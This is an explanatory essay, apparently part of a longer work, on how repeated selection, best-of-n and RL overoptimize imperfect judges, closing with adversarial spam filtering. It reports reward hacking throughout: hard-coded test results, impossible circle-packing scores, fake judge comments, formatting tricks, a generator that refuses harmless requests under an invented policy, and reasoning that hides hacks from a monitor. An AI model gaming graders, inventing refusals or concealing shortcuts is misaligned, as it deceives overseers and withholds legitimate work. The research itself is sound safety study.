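Repeated selection can favor lucky candidates even when the scoring rule is sound. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied small Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a model received four of its failures and wrote four new versions of its instruction. The system tested these on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang marked the answers by fixed rules and measured true accuracy on 600 separate questions.

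The first rewrite often helped, because the models started from a one-sentence instruction. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved it, depending on the model and task. When the system used the same 16 questions for every round of selection, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on separate ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

This is the winner's curse again, but reusing the questions also causes what Hu and Tang call *lock-in*. An instruction that wins partly by luck sets an inflated score that later ones must beat. Suppose the current instruction is right 70% of the time but got 13 of the 16 test questions right, or 81%. A better one that is right 75% of the time needs at least 14 to replace it. If its results are independent of the current instruction's, the chance of that is about 20%. If the current instruction had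 scored 11, close to its true accuracy, the chance would have been 63%.

Lock-in can therefore block real improvements, but it can also keep out harmful changes that happen to score well. Drawing new questions every round removes both the inflated target and this accidental protection. Suppose every rewrite is truly 2 points worse than its parent, and the measured difference between them has a standard deviation of 10 points. A system that tries one rewrite per round and accepts any measured gain will accept 42% of them. It loses an average of 0.84 points per round, or about 17 over 20 rounds, although every change it accepts looks like an improvement.

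The results are consistent with lock-in but don't show how much it matters. With 16 questions, the measured gains from replacing an already selected instruction were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in a model without reused questions. Some late rewrites seemed slightly better than the current instruction and almost none replaced it, but the differences were too small to measure reliably. Hu and Tang also drew new questions every round in three runs of one setting, and final accuracy did not improve.

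### Rules for accepting a change

The usual rule, *greedy acceptance*, keeps the best candidate if it scores higher than the current version. It seems too lenient if most changes are harmful. Suppose the true effects of proposed changes have an average of μ and a standard deviation of *s*, and measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of *e*. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of a change's true effect is

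μ + s² / (s² + e²) × (measured gain − μ)

This estimate is positive only if

measured gain > −μ × e² / s²

If the average change does no harm, the threshold is zero and greedy acceptance is right. If *s* is 5, *e* is 10 and the average change does 5 points of harm, the threshold is 20 points. The formula covers only the immediate decision and leaves out how accepting a change affects later rounds.

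Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with stricter rules in experiments whose main design they fixed in advance. One rule used a version of this formula, with μ and *s* taken from earlier runs. Another, *select-then-confirm*, picked a winner on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. A third accepted only changes that passed McNemar's test, a significance test based on the questions where the two versions' results differ.

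None of these rules did better than greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the formula-based rule ended 2.1 points lower on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, though both differences could have been due to chance. McNemar's test reduced the improvement on question classification by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models tested. It rejected many bad changes, but also good ones that it could not confirm with 16 questions.

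More questions helped on some tasks. Increasing the number from 16 to 256 raised the smaller model's true gain on question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On school mathematics, more questions had no clear benefit, and no method gained more than 3.1 points.

### Real gains, and how much repetition adds

Repeated selection can work well when each decision rests on enough evidence. In *Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent improved the prompts, tools and control rules that another used to operate a simulated robot arm. In each of 30 rounds, the first agent studied the robot's attempts and proposed a change. The system accepted the change only if the robot then succeeded more often on the same set of cases. With 100 cases per round, the success rate on different tasks rose from 51% to 67%.

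With 10 training cases, success on those cases rose from 30% to 70%, but success on the separate tasks reached only 54%. With 5 training cases, success on the separate tasks fell to 47%, below the starting point. Accepting every proposed change gave worse results. With 100 cases, success on the training cases rose from 42% to 47%, then dropped to 34% by the eighth round, and Wei and colleagues stopped that run after ten rounds. With 5 cases, success on the training cases fell from 40% to zero within 20 rounds.

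Wei and colleagues used the same basic rule as greedy acceptance, with one candidate per round, so improvement did not require a strict significance test. The evidence is still thin, because they ran only one campaign for each number of cases and the 16-point gain has a standard error of roughly 7 points if the attempts were independent. The simulator also detected success directly, whereas an LLM judge watching and grading the robot could have introduced errors for the search to exploit.

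Independent sampling often does nearly as well as repeated selection when both use the same number of tokens. On five programming problems, Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary methods with a baseline that wrote every program from scratch. Earlier comparisons had matched the number of programs, but an evolved program used about six times as many tokens as an independent one because its prompt included the parent program and other earlier results. When both approaches had the same number of tokens and the experimenters had removed the exploits they found, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

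In the other three, the margin was 23% to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good solution to this problem keeps producing improvements for a long time, whereas on the other problems a fresh attempt is almost as good as an edit. These margins might have been larger in a longer comparison, since evolution was still improving at the end and independent sampling had mostly levelled off.

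If good descriptions are already common among the shop's ordinary drafts, repeated selection may improve quality very little, and it would increase the risk of combining the judge's faults.

### Checking the winners and repairing the evaluator

Fresh test questions can correct for luck. Hu and Tang tested the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a run with 16 questions uses to test its candidates. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was enough to detect a badly inflated result but not to confirm an improvement of two or three points.

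Testing on held-out cases does not reveal the judge's errors if the same judge grades them. Wahi set aside 19 of 100 cases and found that an optimization run raised the pass rate by 10.5 points on those cases and 11.1 points on the other 81. The similar gains are some evidence that the prompt had not just overfitted to its training cases, but a shortcut that the judge wrongly passed in every kind of case would have produced the same pattern.

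A separate check can look for exploits directly. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had a second language model inspect every new program and bar suspected hacks from becoming parents. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The check flagged 7.8% of a stronger model's programs in one setting and 16.6% in another, but none from a weaker model. Each setting had only two runs.

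Without the check, the stronger model's highest recorded score was above ten billion, although the best valid packings scored about 2.636. Ishibashi and colleagues say that the check improved the search, but their table of results does not show this. Searches without the check found equally good or better packings once scores above 3 were discarded. That rule was enough to pick out a valid result because a score of ten billion is obviously impossible, but the shop has no such limit for a product description's score.

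The timing of the check also matters. Oved and colleagues re-ran the best scheduling programs after the searches had finished and gave credit only to those that scheduled every transaction. One method's advantage over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. They had to drop three runs because every leading program in them used the exploit. A check before each new round could have kept programs with the exploit from becoming parents.

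Re-running a program does not always expose an exploit. In a problem about sending data between cloud servers, the evaluator calculated costs from network data that the program had supplied, so running the program again reproduced the false cost. Oved and colleagues caught the exploit only by comparing the supplied data with the real network.

Wahi recommends adding a few *canary cases*, which are test cases that no honest answer can pass. The idea came from a faulty test case that required a model to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. Several runs passed it because the models had found saved copies of the expected answers. The models scored 100% with access to those files and 68.1% without it. Canary cases are good at revealing leaked answers, but they would not reveal that a judge gives higher scores to answers containing certain words.

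Repairing the evaluator can remove a known exploit. Poudel and colleagues added a check that each program returned the right number of cache entries, and treated failures as invalid rather than low-scoring so that they could not enter the search. Learned judges are harder to repair. Wahi revised the instructions for a judge of code quality four times, including specific rules about known defects, but exact agreement with the reference ratings fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%.

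If the shop repeated its selection, it could reject descriptions that mention unlisted awards before they are used to seed the next round, and have people grade a sample of winners from every round. It should also keep the winners from earlier rounds. Then, if the judge's scores keep rising while the human grades start to fall, the shop can repair the judge and continue from the last round that people rated well.

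## Selection compared with reinforcement learning

Unlike a single round of best-of-n, RL changes the generator's weights, and each training step starts from the generator that the previous step produced, so small gains can add up. Repeated selection also accumulates gains, but it doesn't change the weights. Comparing all three can therefore help separate the effects of accumulation from the effects of changed weights.

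RL algorithms use a *gradient*, a calculation of how to adjust each weight so that highly scored outputs become more likely. The evidence mostly suggests that how far a process can move away from ordinary outputs depends more on whether the pressure is one-shot or cumulative than on whether the process uses a gradient. This distinction explains less about what happens afterwards, because an exploit learned into the weights can persist after the judge is no longer used and affect other tasks.

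| | One round of best-of-n | Repeated selection | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of each round | The original generator | The last winners | The last version of the weights |
| Reach | At most *n* times the base rate | Can multiply over rounds | Can multiply over steps |
| What remains without the judge | The chosen outputs | The winners, or a revised prompt | A changed generator |
| Effect on other tasks | None | Only where someone reuses a winner or prompt | Possible on any task |
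| Main cost | *n* drafts for every output | Several rounds for every result | A large cost once, then one draft per output |
| What people can inspect | Every candidate | Every candidate and its ancestors | Logs and saved versions, but the weights are not readable |

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues applied best-of-n and RL to the same generator and the same judges. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for true quality. The researchers took 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of written instructions and labeled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one. They trained judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and held back the rest for testing. The main generator was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. For RL, they used PPO, mostly without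 a KL penalty.

With both methods, true quality rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gain in quality = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gain in quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

The values of α and β differ between methods and judges. The α term is a gain proportional to *d*. The judge's score also rises roughly in proportion to *d*, but more steeply, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference in slope as the regressional effect, or winner's curse. The β term is a loss that eventually outweighs the gain, which they attribute mainly to the extremal effect, as outputs move outside the range covered by the judge's training. Larger judges had a smaller β, but in RL, α hardly depended on the judge's size. The RL formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

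"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on pools of up to 1,000 draws. The formula's predictions then held up in tests with pools of up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats of KL divergence.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the formula puts peak quality at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. Quality falls back to its starting level at *d* = 4, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million draws. In the RL runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling *d* took about twice as many steps. Best-of-n always samples from the original generator, while each RL step modifies the result of the one before. A developer can therefore go far past the peak in RL by letting a run continue, but doing so with best-of-n quickly requires an impractical number of draws.

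RL also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach peak quality. When Gao and colleagues plotted quality against the judge's score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. RL at first gained less quality than best-of-n for the same rise in score, but it peaked at a higher quality, so using a gradient did not in itself make the outcome worse.

A KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the quality available at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between score and quality. The amount of data used to train the judge mattered more than the generator's size, and judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

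The RL formula also suggests how much it would help to keep replacing the judge. Suppose *k* reward models, each trained on fresh labels, take turns over equal parts of the total distance *d*. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, then

gain = k × (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

The new judges add β × d × ln k to the gain. They do not reduce the winner's curse, which is in the α term. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large enough *k*, since otherwise quality could grow without limit.

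Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a generator directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The models that could move furthest from the original model were at their best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

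The RL formula fitted these results well, but so did a formula with the best-of-n shape, so the two curves may not reflect a fundamental difference between the methods. Unlike in the OpenAI experiment, smaller generators overoptimized much sooner. That may be because these methods use one network as both generator and judge, so a smaller generator also means a weaker judge.

### When best-of-n approximates RL

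RL with a KL penalty usually tries to maximize

average score − c × KL

where *c* is the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution, in which each output's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(score / c)

Soft best-of-n with λ = 1/c approaches the same distribution as its pool grows.

Ordinary best-of-n is closely related. Let *t* be an output's percentile among the generator's ordinary outputs for the same prompt, and suppose that no outputs tie. Best-of-n multiplies the output's probability by

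n × t^(n−1) = n × e^((n−1) × ln t)

The best-of-*n* distribution is exactly the RL solution when ln *t* replaces the score and the penalty coefficient *c* is 1/(*n*−1). Best-of-*n* is therefore equivalent to ideal RL on a rescaled judge score, with a penalty that weakens as *n* grows.

The two approaches should therefore make similar mistakes at moderate strength. In the five-output example, best-of-n with ten draws from judge A gives an average quality of 0.67 at a KL of 1.29 nats. Ideal RL on the same judge's raw scores, with *c* set to give the same KL, gives 0.66. The worst exploit, *e*, makes up about 7% of outputs under RL and 5% under best-of-n.

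Ideal RL, however, has no equivalent of the factor-*n* limit. Suppose an exploit occurs once in a trillion drafts and scores at least 1 point above every honest draft. If *c* is 0.02, ideal RL multiplies the exploit's odds against any honest draft by at least e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, so almost every output becomes the exploit. Best-of-*n* would need roughly a trillion drafts to find it. But an actual RL run learns only from the outputs it samples, so, like repeated selection, it needs partial versions that already score well to reach such a rare exploit.

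Real RL also uses KL much less efficiently than it should in theory. Ideal RL gets the highest possible average score from a given amount of KL, so RL should never need more KL than best-of-n to reach the same score. Gao and colleagues found that it needed far more. They point out that a change unrelated to the score increases KL without improving the score.

The theory also treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for every prompt. If the shop trained its generator on kettles, its descriptions of toasters would change too.

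### Training on the winners

A developer can also select outputs by best-of-n and then train the generator on them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) notes that the developers of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 all used this kind of selection.

Training on winners turns one-shot selection into cumulative pressure. The winner of *n* draws falls below percentile *t* with probability t^n. If the generator learns to reproduce such winners exactly, the winner of *n* draws from the new generator falls below *t* with probability

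(t^n)^n = t^(n²)

If a generator is trained after each round to imitate the winners exactly, *k* rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round with n^k draws. Six rounds of ten draws would match one round of a million. With judge A, a generator trained on two rounds of best-of-10 would have an average quality of 0.29 even without the judge, as low as with best-of-100. Real training does not imitate the winners exactly, and a generator has less chance to learn an exploit that never appears among them.

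Africa and Mani tried to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the training that follows. They fine-tuned models to misbehave in particular ways, had them write new answers, and trained them again on those answers. Several methods kept the highest-scoring of *k* answers, using scores such as the model's own confidence. They proved that if higher-scoring answers misbehave more often, this kind of selection increases misbehaviour, and the effect does not shrink as *k* increases.

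Africa and Mani tested how selection affects reward hacking, such as hard-coding the expected results of tests, by varying *k* from 1 to 16 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Increasing *k* had no consistent effect. Hacking fell by 22 percentage points under one method and 17 under another even with *k* = 1, which involves no selection, and larger values seldom reduced it more. The scores were only weakly related to hacking. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, for example, the hacking rate stayed between 47% and 56% from the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to the highest. Africa and Mani conclude that training a model on its own answers caused most of the change, whichever answers the method chose.

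Selection increased *sycophancy*, measured here as how often the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Training on a single unselected answer per prompt barely changed this rate, lowering it by 0.7 points, while training on the most confident of three answers raised it by 4.2 points. Selection by a separate reward model also raised it.

These results show that selected outputs can be fairly harmless as training data if the score is unrelated to the fault. They are weaker evidence about a judge that strongly favours a rare exploit, because a pool of 16 answers would seldom contain the exploit.

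### Equal numbers of attempts

If accumulation were all that mattered, evolutionary search should find about as many exploits as RL from the same number of attempts. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, using 72 simulated rule systems, such as those for airline tickets or drug patents. A language model wrote strategies for doing well under the rules. A second model translated each strategy into actions and scored the outcome using a fixed scheme.

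The system added a rule against each loophole as the search found it, both in RL and in the two repeated methods that left the weights unchanged. One of these, iterative prompting, showed the generator the growing list of rules. The other, evolutionary search, used a language model to combine and vary earlier strategies. Best-of-n made all its attempts in one round. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

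| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| RL | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

RL led by more than 7 points on the real regulations, whose loopholes authorities later closed. Evolutionary search matched RL on the planted loopholes and beat it by about 7 points in the fictional worlds, where a single round of best-of-n did best. Neither the gradient nor accumulation explains all of these results.

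Liu, Mou and colleagues also report that, in one simulated social-media environment, RL reached 25 times the highest score of iterative prompting, which does not update weights. Iterative prompting was the weakest method on real regulations, so the result does not show a 25-fold advantage over evolutionary search. The equal budget counted only attempts, not the compute used to update the weights.

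RL's advantage on real regulations may come partly from the added rules. Each new rule blocked an exploit that had been working, so the generator had to keep finding others. With a fixed judge, the generator would face no such pressure and could keep using the first good exploit it found.

### RL against LLM judges

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, but more recent RL runs have produced text that seems aimed at the judge itself.

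Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the OpenAI experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to match its scores, then trained three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters each against those judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

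Every generator trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, but one generator had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them and add a favourable assessment of its own refusal. All 100 answers the researchers inspected used this strategy. It also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, where the 8-billion-parameter generator beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, close to the leading score of 92.4%.

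The gold judge had the same weakness as the judge used in training, so the exploit looked like an improvement in quality. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, generators could exploit those judges but no longer scored well with the gold judge. Learning from the reasoning may have passed on some of the gold judge's faults as well as its standards.

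An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown which judge was safer to train against. The largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the smaller of the two main reasoning judges scored 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge.

RL doesn't always find an available exploit. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs with different models and task mixtures. Only one of the runs went wrong. That run trained a small Qwen model on general-knowledge questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. After about 400 steps, the model began to write long answers with headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context, and its scores rose sharply.

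The habit carried over to questions that Su had not used in training. At the end of the run, the judge marked 31.3% of a sample of these answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Five repeat gradings gave nearly the same result, so the judge was consistently wrong. The fault could also be exploited without RL. When Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to answers from models that had not learned the exploit, while keeping the content, the answers' scores rose by 7 to 13 points.

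Su then switched to a much shorter grading prompt and saw no further reward hacking in many later runs. But 15 of the first 16 runs had shown no reward hacking either, so this is only modest evidence that the new prompt fixed the problem.

### Training a critic alongside the generator

In debate training, a fixed judge gets help from a critic that changes along with the generator. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker, fixed Gemini model read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was *r*, the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

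Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

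| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Peak accuracy was only about two points higher, which closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Avoiding a later decline is probably more useful, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

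The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues had to penalize criticisms longer than a set limit, between 50 and 150 words. Even then, some criticisms used bold text and emphatic language, and with a weaker judge the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the criticism partly made up for the weaker judge. Critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic.

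Other studies had less favourable results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found that debate training made solutions more accurate but that critics increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that the generator could solve most of the easier problems before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning. They also report that Gould and colleagues used best-of-n as a less compute-intensive substitute for debate training. In that study, a round of criticism improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little. The benefits of training a critic may therefore depend on changing its weights over many steps.

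In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something in the process prevents it. All their runs without a critic support this. Su's 15 normal runs show that an ordinary amount of training can still miss a flaw that is easy to exploit.

### What stays in the weights

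A generator trained with RL can reuse an exploit in work that the judge never scores. Su's model used its formatting trick on a new set of questions, and the refusal strategy worked on Arena-Hard. In the simulated regulations, RL on the real cases alone also made the generator better at finding planted loopholes. Its best saved version found over 15 points more of them than a generator trained with RL directly on the planted cases. Picking the best of several versions exaggerates this gain, but the result still suggests that the generator learned something more general than a list of tricks.

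Narrow training can also change behaviour unrelated to the original task, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Africa and Mani produced it deliberately by fine-tuning models on risky financial advice, after which the models showed harmful tendencies in other areas. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which observed that reward hacking can also have this effect.

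Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that if a coding model often earns reward by altering the tests it is supposed to pass, training may strengthen both that specific trick and a general tendency to reach goals by any means. Selection alone cannot have this effect because it leaves the generator unchanged.

Instructions may not reverse what RL has trained a generator to do. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but RL trained them to solve the problems correctly anyway, because correct solutions earned more reward. Critics told to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training but rarely did later. In these cases the reward had more influence than the prompt, so a shop that had rewarded its generator long enough for inventing awards could not rely on a new instruction to stop it.

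Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

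The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop.

Selection can also hide shortcuts. If the shop rejected every draft whose reasoning mentioned a shortcut, any shortcuts left on its site would come from drafts that didn't mention them. But the generator would still mention shortcuts as often as before, and the rejected drafts would still be available to read.

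### Costs and records

Best-of-n needs little setup but requires *n* drafts for every result, while RL needs a lot of computation for training and then only one draft per result. In the longest runs by Liu, Yu and colleagues, training took about 120 hours on four machines with eight A100 processors each, plus four more machines for a reasoning judge. The generator wrote at least 1.2 million answers for the judge to score. If RL and best-of-100 gave equally good descriptions, the shop would need to publish more than 12,000 before RL used fewer drafts in total, counting those written during training. Debate training would take more computation, since half of each batch trains the critic and learning is slower.

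Best-of-n would also make it easier for the shop to recover from a mistake. If the shop kept all its drafts, it could repair the judge and score them again. With repeated selection, it could restart from an earlier round. After RL, it would have to return to a saved version of the generator from before the exploit took hold. It could not identify that version from the judge's scores, because they would have risen throughout training.

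## Spam filters and senders who adapt

The shop can inspect, retrain or switch off its own generator, but an email provider has no such control over spammers. Spammers are strategic generators who send messages in bulk, find out which ones get through and change the rest. Spam filters have faced them for more than twenty years, and that history shows how quickly a judge can fail and which defences don't depend on the judge.

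### How a statistical filter scores a message

The classic statistical filter is *naive Bayes*. Its developers train it on messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. For each word, the filter compares how often the word appears in the two kinds of mail, then adds up the results:

score = ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The first term is zero if half of all mail is spam. Suppose that is so, and that four words have these frequencies:

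| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 10% | 0.1% | +4.61 |
| discount | 8% | 2% | +1.39 |
| meeting | 0.5% | 5% | −2.30 |
| attached | 1% | 8% | −2.08 |

If the filter counts only the words a message contains, a message with "discount" and "pills" scores 5.99, or odds of 400 to 1 that it is spam. A filter that blocks everything above 2.20, or odds of 9 to 1, would block this message. Adding "meeting" and "attached" lowers the score to 1.61, or odds of 5 to 1, so the message gets through with its offer unchanged.

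The filter is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail. Each word therefore raises or lowers the spam score by a fixed amount, regardless of the words around it, so enough ordinary words can outweigh any sales pitch.

### What a message has to earn

A spammer profits from a message if

cost of sending < P(message gets through) × P(sale if it does) × profit per sale

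Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured the two probabilities together in *Spamalytics* (2008). They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. Over 26 days, 347.6 million of these messages produced 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million messages.

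The purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. If the spammer kept half and the pharmacy the rest, as Kanich and colleagues assume, the break-even cost of sending was $3.93 per million. Firms that sent spam for hire charged a little under $80 per million, about 20 times the break-even cost. To break even at that price, the campaign would have needed one sale for every 610,000 messages.

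Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's operators were probably selling the pills themselves, so their main expense was the work of two or three good programmers. They estimate that pharmacy spam could have brought in about $3.5 million in revenue a year for the whole network. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 28 sales from one campaign, and they warn against applying their conversion rate elsewhere.

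This campaign was profitable even though some email providers had good filters. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox, and Hotmail let in none. But a commercial filter at their university, on slightly lenient settings, let in one in 760, and many smaller email domains seemed to have no effective filter at all. A spammer who can write to everyone can profit even if only some of the filters are weak. If sending costs almost nothing, a spammer can also offset a filter that halves the pass rate by sending twice as many messages.

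### Who moves first, and what a change costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat filtering as a game in which each side has costs and gains. The filter's operator first trains it on ordinary mail. The sender then looks for the cheapest change that would get each blocked message through, and makes it only if

cost of the change < value of getting through − value of being blocked

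In their main experiment, getting through was worth 20 and each added word cost 1, so the sender could afford up to 20 words.

The operator moves next. If the operator knows the sender's costs, the operator can work out which spam messages the sender would have turned into any given innocent-looking one. Adding up the probabilities of those originals gives the chance that spam would arrive in that form:

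P(seen message | spam) = Σ P(original | spam), over all originals that the sender would change into it

A message just below the blocking threshold then looks suspicious, because a sender who pays for each word stops adding them as soon as the message passes. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages:

| Filter and spam | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
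|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, after the sender adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, after the sender adds words | 93 | 0 |

The anticipating filter recovered everything the sender had gained. It also blocked less legitimate mail, because when spammers disguise their messages, a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate. When the sender replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the anticipating filter missed 164.

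These results depend on the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs exactly and that the sender didn't realise the filter was anticipating the changes. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the sender added in one round came to look like signs of spam, so the sender dropped them. The words then stopped looking like signs of spam, and the sender could use them again.

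*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) instead has the judge's designer move first and publish the rule. A "Contestant" then sees the rule and may accept a penalty to change an input. The designer wants verdicts that are correct for the original input, so the rule has to account for the changes the Contestant will make in response.

They give the example of a school that uses the number of books at home to predict which pupils will do well. Suppose it wants pupils from homes with more than 50 books, and any family would buy up to 19 extra books to win a place. If the school sets the bar at 50, families with as few as 31 books will buy enough to get in. If it sets the bar at 70, only families that already had more than 50 will reach it. The published rule then classifies every family correctly, although a family with 55 books has to buy 15 more to get in.

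This works because the cost of a change depends only on one value for the starting point and another for the end point, which Hardt and colleagues call a *separable* cost. For such costs, they give an efficient algorithm that learns a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples. A spammer's costs can be roughly separable. A message that spreads malware is nearly worthless to the sender without its link, so a filter that relies on the link is harder to fool than one that relies on wording.

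Without restrictions on how difficult different changes are for the sender, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes finding the best rule as intractable. In practice, operators face an earlier problem, because they can't tell how far to move the filter's threshold if they don't know how difficult those changes are.

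Hardt and colleagues point out that secret rules leak and that outsiders can often learn them from verdicts. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find that secrecy can also increase the judge's mistakes. In their model, people can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. If each older rule counts 90% as much as the one after it, the judge can make ten times as many mistakes in the worst case as it would with a public rule.

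One reason is that a sender who can see that no practical change would get a message past the filter has no reason to alter it, so the operator sees the original. A sender who is guessing may alter it anyway, which makes the filter's new training data less informative. These bounds are for the hardest cases and don't show that an ordinary provider would do better by publishing its filter.

### When senders adapted and filters retrained

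In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how much added words could weaken realistic filters. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a *maximum entropy* filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter sets its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. At the same rate of wrongly blocked mail, it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

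The filter was also easier to fool once a sender could test it. The table shows how many words a sender had to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| What the sender knows | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Only public collections of text | 112 words | 149 words |
| Verdicts on about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Verdicts on about 60,000 to 70,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

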